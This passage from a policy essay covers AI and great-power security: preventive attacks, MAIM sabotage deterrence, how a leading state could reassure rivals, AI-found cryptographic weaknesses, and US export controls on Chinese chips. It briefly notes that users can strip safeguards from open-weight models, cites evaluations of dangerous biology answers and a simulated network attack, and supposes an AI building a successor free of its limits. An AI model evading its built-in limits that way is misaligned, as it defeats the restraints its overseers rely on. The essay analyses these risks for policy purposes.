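Fearon worries more about dangerous weapons spreading to small groups. A state considering a biological weapon has to fear retaliation and infection of its own people, but those fears may not restrain a terrorist. Recent tests give this concern some support. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, though the tests measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model they run themselves. Kimi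 K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, although UK AISI and CAISI note that the network had no active defenders. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the frontier, some abilities that a government hoped to keep to itself will soon be available to anyone with enough hardware.

Only a nuclear war could fully test a disarming strike, but exercises could provide partial evidence. A navy could give AI-equipped hunters all its sensor data and see whether they could track its own submarines continuously for months while the submarine crews used decoys and changed course at random. The results would seriously weaken Fearon's case only if the hunters tracked every submarine, since a few survivors could still destroy cities. Governments would probably keep the results secret, so scholars may have to infer them from changes in how states deploy their forces.

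### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent discovery shows how an exclusive advantage might work. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

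Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects American government systems, called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call. Bitcoin fell sharply as investors tried to judge how serious the problem was.

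For a time, then, Washington knew about weaknesses that other governments may not have known about. The value of this knowledge depends on details that the companies have withheld. If a weakness made it possible to read encrypted messages, an intelligence agency could learn a rival's plans and decode messages it had recorded years earlier. If it allowed digital signatures to be forged, an attacker might be able to pass off malicious software as a genuine update. Either would be a major advantage in espionage or at the start of a war. There is no public evidence that the United States has used the weaknesses in either way.

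A government that wants to exploit such a discovery has to leave its own citizens exposed, because they use the same cryptography. In this case the NSA urged everyone to upgrade, which will also protect China's communications if China follows the advice. Rival researchers also now know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find.

The secret may not last long, since two companies found weaknesses independently. British intelligence kept public-key cryptography secret for years, but it did not face several laboratories running similar AI systems. If Chinese models stay four to eight months behind, Chinese researchers could have comparable tools in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their systems in the first half of that year, several years earlier than they had intended. Organisations that move more slowly could still be exposed when others find the same flaws.

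Other countries can protect themselves without knowing what the flaws are. The newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics, and the two companies say the flaws do not affect these standards. Any government can adopt them, but this will not protect messages that someone has already recorded. The government also has to find every system that uses the older methods, while Washington knows which ones to replace first. For nuclear orders, Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If they use each code only once, a mathematical breakthrough will not help an eavesdropper without the table.

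## Could a lead provoke a preventive attack, and could the leader reassure its rival?

Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. A government that feared being disarmed might still attack a rival's AI programme while it could. Its decision would depend on how large and sudden a shift in power it expected, and on whether an attack could prevent that shift. The leading state can influence the decision by protecting its programme, threatening to retaliate, or convincing its rival that it would not abuse its lead.

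### When attacking looks better than waiting

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell analysed the commitment problem that Fearon had described. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's article as a standard demonstration that this problem can cause war even between fully informed states.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war if it fights now but only a 0.1 chance from next year, and fighting costs it 0.1 a year. War is therefore worth 0.4 a year to that state if it starts now and nothing if it starts later, so the most the state can get by waiting is 1, the whole of this year's prize.

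If the state values each year at δ times the year before, war is worth 0.4/(1 − δ) in total. Peace is worth at most 1, so the state attacks if δ is above 0.6. At a δ of 0.9, for example, war is worth 4.

Nobody can be certain that AI will shift power this much. Let *q* be the chance that the shift happens next year. If it doesn't happen, the state can still fight a war worth 4, so its rival has to keep offering it at least that much. Peace this year is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 4, or 4.6 − 3.6*q*, which is less than 4 when *q* is above one-sixth. A government that cares about the future might attack even if it thinks the shift probably won't happen.

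The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over eight years, by 0.05 a year. War next year is then worth 3.5 to the state, so peace this year can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. The rival can therefore offer the state enough to avoid war, both this year and in every later year.

These calculations assume that a war would settle who gets the prize. But an attack on a nuclear power's AI programme would not conquer the country, and might not even stop the programme. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability *s*. If the attacker keeps its position, worth 4, when the attack succeeds and gets nothing when it fails, the attack is worth 4*s*. With a one-in-five chance of success, that is 0.8. Peace can be worth 1, so the attacker should stay at peace even if it is certain that power will shift.

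If the attacker thinks the shift has only a 50 per cent chance of happening, peace is worth up to 2.8, and *s* has to be above 70 per cent. If a failed attack would also bring retaliation that causes a loss of 10, equal to the value of holding the whole prize for ever, *s* has to be above 91 per cent.

A low chance of success deters covert sabotage less than it deters an open attack. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that if a state would lose almost nothing by attacking, it has little reason not to try. A state that expects nobody to trace the attack can also expect to keep whatever its rival is offering in exchange for peace.

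### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that states will threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. In their view, rivals have reason to act whether or not the leader can control its superintelligence, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would still endanger the rivals.

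The three say they are describing incentives that already exist, not calling for attacks. To make the situation more stable, they want governments to discuss what would provoke sabotage, agree on responses that escalate from mild ones, and give each other some view of their projects. *Against racing to AGI* notes that MAIM would slow development on both sides, whereas racing speeds it up. But if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of military strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and to disrupt it. Each government would therefore have to leave one of its most valuable projects exposed.

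Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can still affect how a state races. If rivals threaten to sabotage only the most dangerous step, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider to be AI research with no humans involved, the state has a reason to choose a safer route. It also has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. This is a reasonable reply, but it is a more modest claim than the original proposal, which was that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

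Another objection is that nobody would know when to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that MAD has a clear red line, a nuclear attack (Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that it falls short. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can work. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyber-attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. But everyone would notice an attack that shut down the power grid, while a company could automate its research gradually and in private, which weakens the comparison.

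Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and that critics are wrong to judge it as a threat of retaliation. A saboteur can therefore deter without admitting responsibility. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees this reliance on striking first as the main flaw. MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first and get away with it, whereas the Cold War was stable because neither could. Mazarr expects the two governments to watch each other with near-paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make a race to superintelligence dangerous even without MAIM. They are right, but staying ready to attack makes the consequences of each mistake more serious.

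Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down. That outcome need not mean war, but it should worry governments most. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and the second and third are linked, since China would be less likely to act if it expected the Americans to escalate.

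### Why an attack may be unlikely

Researchers at RAND are more doubtful that fear of AI would lead to war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify the factors that increase or reduce the pressure to attack, apply them to three scenarios, and find the probability of war low in absolute terms. In a separate article, Burdette, Mueller and others list six ways AI could cause a major war but argue that it probably won't. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme of this debate and Burdette's group at the other.

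Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. If this is right, most of the debate is about the less likely attacker. It focuses on what China might do as the United States pulls ahead, but an American government that already had AGI might be more tempted to act to stop China from catching up. The closest precedent is reassuring, because the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet bomb programme. But the United States had few bombs at first, and it did not know how soon the Soviet Union would succeed.

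Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Officials without direct experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and a rival's programme may be impossible to eliminate. It is also hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

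Mazarr also argues that if superintelligence arrives through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, no single moment will give one country complete control. This resembles the version of Powell's problem in which power shifts over eight years and the two sides can keep making deals. The case against war therefore depends partly on technical forecasts. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden change could still behave dangerously.

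*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models a single encounter between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in the model, but both states end up sabotaging each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma with sabotage in place of racing. But real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that sabotages its rival today could lose its cooperation later.

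Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, but that conflict was not about AI. Mueller notes that the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry in a war over Taiwan, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack. One is for a state to protect its AI programme so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. The state has to pay for most of this protection in advance, and the precautions may slow its own research. Partial protection may also achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Mueller counts striking first at the rival's means of attack as part of this approach, but warns that doing so could start the war it was meant to avoid.

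A state can also threaten to retaliate, which may be cheaper because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. The threat is credible against a large open attack but much less so against a small or deniable one. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI programme in return may not be enough to deter it, since a state that is losing the race might gladly accept equal damage to both programmes. An explicit red line makes a threat clearer, but it also shows an opponent how far it can safely go.

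The remaining approach is to make peace more attractive. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. The United States could offer them technology exchanges or more openness about its plans, or even leave its own AI infrastructure vulnerable. Such offers also have credibility problems, and they work best when the benefits continue as long as the other side behaves well.

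These approaches can undermine one another. A state cannot fully protect its data centres while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but help the rival attack. Forces needed for retaliation can look like preparations for a first strike, which is the security dilemma. Some measures, such as backup capacity and the ability to identify an attacker, avoid this conflict because they threaten nobody. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build on such measures in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

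Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises by both governments not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to watch China's progress closely and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. This plan directly conflicts with MAIM because it protects facilities that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work.

Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI affects stability more than what AI can do. Chinese leaders might attack because they wrongly thought an American system was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, or they might ignore a real danger. Beijing may also prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case an attack would destroy the technology Beijing hoped to steal.

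Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, though AI companies, which have a strong interest in attracting investors, influence public expectations more than the US government does. The newsletter Import AI draws a related difficulty from the RAND research: officials need to know how powerful AI might become, but those who believe it will be overwhelmingly powerful may be more willing to attack. In an earlier RAND paper, Mueller says uncertainty could either increase the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking a great risk to avoid a danger they cannot measure.

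### How a leader could make restraint believable

Patell and Guest examine reassurance in more detail, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They present reassurance as a way to protect Americans from war, not as a favour to China. They note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

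A promise needs some cost behind it to be credible. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | Voters may not care, and other countries may be too weak to punish it |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
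| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Putting valuable assets in another party's hands | The assets may be worth too little, or the state may take them back |

The examples for sunk and installment costs come from research on how states show that they are willing to fight, but these costs don't work well for showing restraint. Suppose a war would cost the United States 20, and dominating the world would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government will therefore pay any sum that the restrained one will, so China learns nothing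 from the payment.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they make a state lose more if it breaks its promise. In this example, a penalty of at least 100 would make even an aggressive government keep its word, so China would not need to know which kind of government it faced. Patell and Guest suggest creating a reducible cost by housing many American AI chips in a country where Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rivals.

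A stronger alternative is to remove the option of attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design certain weapons or that refuse to help with an attack. It might also build weapons that work only in response to aggression. Both would be difficult. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a harmless-looking research system might still produce inventions with military uses. An AI system could also help build a successor without the same limits. A weapon that has to recognise aggression might make mistakes or be deceived. A weapon that switches itself off outside a permitted area would be easier to build. Rivals would also need a way to check that there were no secret systems.

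### Large temptations and changing intentions

A penalty that looks severe today may not deter a country that has gained a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI made the United States vastly richer, it might not miss the chips it had placed abroad, and it might be strong enough to take them back. Foreign disapproval would also matter less to a government that no longer needed other countries. The United States might still keep its word because it would rather be admired than hated as a leader, but Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough.

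A government's intentions can also change. Americans might elect a more aggressive president, or the same leaders might become more ambitious once domination looked easy. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, a rival that believes the United States is restrained today will still attack if it thinks the chance of the United States later becoming aggressive is greater than *c*/*V*, where *c* is what the rival would lose in a war and *V* is what it would lose under American domination. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, the rival attacks when it puts that chance above 20 per cent.

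Other writers think these obstacles are too great. Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment can change the calculation of a state that believes its survival is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja say an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. But Delaney also notes that domination could be costly, because a war with China might interrupt American economic growth.

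### Why an uncertain rival needs less reassurance

Patell and Guest accept that a rival certain of American domination would be very hard to reassure. They think real governments will be much less certain. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to threaten China's survival.

Suppose China puts the first chance at 50 per cent, the second at 60 per cent if the first is true, and the third at 80 per cent if both are. The overall danger is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, just above the 20 per cent at which it would attack. If American reassurance reduced the third figure from 80 to 60 per cent, the danger would fall to 18 per cent and China would not attack. If China were certain of an American advantage, reassurance would have to reduce the third figure to 20 per cent. The restraint might only need to be temporary,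 since China could expect to catch up later.

But reassurance could backfire. Patell and Guest warn that special rules for AI weapons might suggest that the United States expects to have such weapons soon. If those rules led China to put the probability that a decisive advantage is possible at 80 per cent instead of 50, the danger in this example would rise from 18 to about 29 per cent.

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The government could appoint leaders with a record of restraint, and Congress could take a larger role in decisions to use force. Regular diplomacy would show whether American intentions were changing. China would have reason to discount the larger role for Congress, because presidents ordered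 air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without congressional approval. New laws would also need careful wording. One proposed definition of a significant armed conflict required members of the armed forces to take part for more than a week, so it might not cover a short attack by autonomous weapons.

### Evidence that would help

The most useful evidence would be records of what Chinese and American leaders privately expect from AI. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that neither side seemed to be thinking about preventive attack, and that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual. Beijing's slow approval of Nvidia chips supports that view. Records showing that Chinese leaders expected an American lead to threaten their rule, and had asked for plans to stop it, would support Hendrycks and his co-authors. Military plans alone would be weaker evidence, since armed forces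 prepare for many wars that their leaders do not want.

Researchers could also test whether promises of restraint work. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Makito Takei, who concluded that the damage to reputation from breaking a promise can make assurances credible. A further experiment could give officials or foreign-policy experts in several countries a scenario about a rival's AI programme, and vary how certain the rival's advantage was and what the rival had promised. If Patell and Guest are right, modest promises should reduce support for an attack when the advantage is uncertain but do little when it is certain. If promises made no difference even when the advantage was uncertain, the result would support the sceptics. Such experiments would not reproduce the secrecy and fear of a real crisis.

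To judge MAIM, researchers would need to know how states respond to sabotage of their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja's theory predicts that they would slow down, choose safer methods or negotiate. Its critics would expect them to hide their work, protect it better and retaliate. Iran's nuclear programme is an imperfect guide, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

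## What export controls have done to China's technology

The United States has used export controls against Chinese technology for years, and economists have begun to measure the results. They apply different tests of success. Washington might want Chinese laboratories to have less compute, Chinese models to improve more slowly, Chinese factories to make worse chips, or China's armed forces to get less use out of American technology. A policy can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. A ban on foreign chips, for example, could leave laboratories short of compute while giving Chinese chipmakers new customers.

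Export controls may be least able to limit military uses of AI, because some military work needs only a few processors. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips, for about $1.7 million, while obscuring their ties to military and intelligence bodies. Fifty-six chips are enough to run an open-weight model, though too few to train a frontier one.

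Success could also mean keeping a lead over China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* By that standard, the controls could be working even if Chinese chips improved, as long as American ones improved faster.

### Comparing sanctioned firms with similar ones

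Most of the statistical research uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Chinese firms file 5 per cent more patents after going on the Entity List than before, while similar firms that are not on it file 15 per cent more over the same period. Researchers would attribute the shortfall of ten percentage points to the sanctions. The method assumes that patent filings would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, so researchers check whether they did in earlier years.

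Comparing sanctioned Chinese firms with unsanctioned ones can mislead for several reasons. The firms Washington picks tend to be larger, more productive and better subsidised than the rest. Crosignani, Han and colleagues found in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a New York Federal Reserve study, that affected American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers who were not on the control lists. This hurts the comparison firms too, so the estimated effect comes out too small. If an unsanctioned rival instead picks up a sanctioned firm's orders, the estimate exaggerates the loss to China as a whole. The October 2022 controls on AI chips cover the entire country, which leaves no unaffected Chinese firms to compare with.

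### Firms on the Entity List

Sanctioned firms seem to patent less. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) studied about 28,000 Chinese firms that patented regularly between 2006 and 2021, 182 of them on the Entity List. They compared firms that Washington added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Sanctions reduced a firm's patents by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent after an adjustment for quality, measured by citations in later patents.

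The entire decline in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners did not patent less, and may have patented more. Patenting also fell less among the leading innovators in each industry. The sanctions therefore seem to have worked largely by breaking up research partnerships, which is not how a ban on AI chips is meant to work. Part of the decline was in patents filed abroad, which a company has less reason to pay for if it expects to lose its foreign customers, regardless of how much it invents.

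Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied research spending from 2015 to 2022 at manufacturing and information technology companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. After matching each sanctioned company with a similar one, they found no significant change in research spending in the year of the sanctions or the year after. Government subsidies rose by about 23 per cent, which may be why research budgets held up. Total assets fell by about 6 per cent, although this result disappeared when they used another method.

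The fall in assets could explain why some other papers found that sanctions stimulate innovation. Those papers measured research spending as a share of a company's assets. A company with assets of 100 that spends 6 on research has a ratio of 6 per cent. If its assets shrink to 94, the ratio rises to 6.4 per cent, even though it spends no more on research.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa 2026) reports much larger financial damage. Of the 1,227 Chinese firms it identifies on the Entity List, 149 had enough financial data between 2012 and 2024 to analyse. Relative to comparable firms, their revenue fell by 58 per cent on average over the five years after listing, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. The drop in revenue grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth. Solvency, the ability to meet debts,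 did not change significantly. But the sample includes only firms with at least three years of data after the sanctions, so it leaves out any that collapsed quickly.

Hayakawa and Yang, by contrast, found no significant change in total income. One reason may be that they counted every publicly traded company in a sanctioned group as sanctioned, although American licensing rules do not automatically extend to affiliates. Including firms that could still buy freely would make the estimated effect smaller. Albertson and colleagues also included privately owned firms and followed them for longer, but their estimate is large even for the first year. Until someone applies both methods to the same firms, the 58 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a typical sanctioned company lost.

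### The 2007 rule on dual-use goods

An older control seems to have had the opposite effect on innovation. In 2007 Washington began requiring a licence for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the American exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 product groups, but officials dropped 18 after a review, leaving 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data up to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

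Affected firms imported 89.5 per cent less of the controlled goods from the United States and 55.4 per cent less from all countries combined, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the loss. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent relative to the comparison firms. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed more than four times as many patents related to those goods.

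That last increase is small in absolute terms, at about 0.07 extra patents per supplier a year, from a base of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues also had to identify suppliers from tax records for 2014, so some firms may have become suppliers because they had innovated, rather than the reverse. In a more closely matched sample of importers, the rise in patents was still statistically significant, but the rise in research spending was not. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the others, so their inventive effort did not bring quick commercial success.

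CEPA cites another study, of dual-use controls from 2007 to 2019, which claims that they led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations".

A firm on the Entity List loses suppliers and research partners while its competitors keep theirs. A product control such as the 2007 rule affects every Chinese firm that uses the product, so a domestic company that learns to make it gains many potential buyers. This explanation fits Cao and colleagues' finding that Chinese firms in fields that supply technology to sanctioned fields patented slightly more, while those that depend on sanctioned fields patented less.

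The length of the period studied may also matter. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years, long enough for new research to produce patents, and the increase grew over that period. Hayakawa and Yang could observe only the first two years. But Albertson and colleagues found that revenue losses also grew over time, so longer studies do not always find less harm from controls.

Patents are also a poor measure of what a company can make. A company might patent several ways around a missing component and still end up with a slower, more expensive product. None of these studies measures the performance of AI chips or models, and only Albertson and colleagues have data from after 2022.

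### China's chips and computing power

For AI itself, researchers have to rely on estimates of chip sales and computing power. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's advanced AI chip market before the controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 its share was 34 per cent, while Huawei had 28 per cent, Alibaba's chip unit 7, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3, according to data from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the combined share of Chinese makers slightly higher.

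Chinese laboratories may still lack enough chips despite Chinese chipmakers' larger share of the market. Nvidia shipped 678,000 in those six months, about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, an increase of at most 270,000, so it replaced at most about half of the missing Nvidia chips, and with weaker ones. IDC's count may also include some smuggled chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, adds that IDC did not say whether Nvidia's share includes the B200 and B300, which are too powerful to qualify for normal American licences.

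The gap is much wider in computing power than in the number of chips:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing power of Huawei's AI chips made in 2026, compared with Nvidia's | Less than 4% |
| The same, if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 | About 4% |
| The same, if Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027 | About 2% |
| Chinese companies' share of the computing power of leading AI chips, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
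| Huawei's Horinger data centre, compared with the world's largest AI data centre | 7% |

The first figure is from Epoch AI. The next two are from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which chose production figures it considered very generous to Huawei. They do look generous for 2026, since Huawei's first-half shipments put it on course for a little over 1.1 million that year. Epoch AI also estimated the ownership share and found it had fallen over time. It later added smuggled chips to its ownership data, which would raise the figure somewhat. The Horinger estimate, from November 2026, appears in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

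SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it gave them all its advanced capacity. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, but a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI identifies as Huawei's main constraint in the near term. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. The high estimate for dies and the low estimate for output are compatible, because China could have plenty of dies but too little memory.

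Moonshot has forecast that its releases would slow without overseas computing power, and Nvidia has received large orders for the weaker card that the controls permit. Both suggest that a lack of computing power constrains Chinese developers. Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. The size of that gap alone doesn't show whether the controls failed to slow Chinese developers or whether the gap would have closed without the controls.

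### Smuggling

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip that researchers use as a common unit. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone suggest nearly 300,000.

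This is much higher than earlier estimates. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 per cent of China's training compute, with a median of 10 per cent. Smuggling may have grown, but researchers have also found more evidence of it, and the two reports measure slightly different things.

Smugglers evade the controls on a large scale, which shows that Chinese developers still depend on American chips. By 2025, according to CNAS, developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips. If smuggled chips provide a third of China's compute, better enforcement could have a large effect on the laboratories that use them.

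Companies caught violating the export controls now pay larger penalties. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for illegal sales of chip technology to China. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, received a $252 million penalty for sending $126 million of equipment to China through a South Korean subsidiary. The case suggests that even large, conspicuous machines can be diverted, at least when the manufacturer is the seller.

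### Whether pressure has sped up self-sufficiency

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have mainly accelerated China's adoption of its own chips and machines. Beijing was already pursuing this goal before the controls. It launched its most ambitious chip programme in 2014 and 2015, and has since spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on it. The programme aimed for China to produce 70 per cent of the chips it uses by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 30 per cent.

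CSIS's better argument is that export controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to switch to domestic chips, because Washington could now cut off their foreign supply at any time. The Chinese government had pressed them to switch for decades, but they preferred foreign chips, which worked better. Chinese firms supplied only 10 to 15 per cent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls tightened, despite years of state support. Their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025.

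The timing supports this argument but does not prove it. Years of investment might have begun to produce results anyway, and most of the gains were probably in equipment for older types of chip. Beijing has also restricted foreign products itself. It reportedly told telecommunications companies in 2024 to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and it has held back Nvidia's H200 even though Washington now allows sales. Some of Huawei's growth in 2026 therefore results from Chinese policy, although earlier American restrictions probably influenced that policy.

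CSIS also notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022 after the controls came in. But the main controls began in October of that year, too late to explain most of the fall.

The controls have probably made Chinese companies adopt domestic chips and tools sooner. There is less evidence that they have brought China closer to making the most advanced chips. American and allied limits on equipment have so far kept SMIC from moving beyond the 7-nanometre generation, several steps behind TSMC. Engineers in Shenzhen have reportedly built an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine using parts from older ASML equipment. If Chinese factories could mass-produce chips with such machines, the case that the controls had backfired would be much stronger.

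Both effects can occur together because Washington restricts several parts of the supply chain. Limits on Nvidia's sales create demand for Huawei's chips, while limits on memory and chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. If Washington restricted only finished chips, Chinese manufacturers would gain customers and could still buy the memory and machines they need to supply them.

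### The cost to American firms

Crosignani and colleagues measured what the controls cost American companies. They compared firms that supplied newly restricted Chinese customers with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected when Washington announced the restrictions. On average, each supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion. Revenue, profits and employment also fell, and bank loans became harder to get. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace their Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

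The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects what investors expected, not money the companies paid. It also covers restrictions on Chinese buyers in many industries, not only AI.

CSIS's study of innovation is narrower and more reassuring. It covers the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares in September 2024. In the two years after the October 2022 controls, the affected companies increased their research spending by 68 per cent compared with the two years before, while the others increased theirs by 27 per cent. After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, both groups increased research spending by about 30 per cent.

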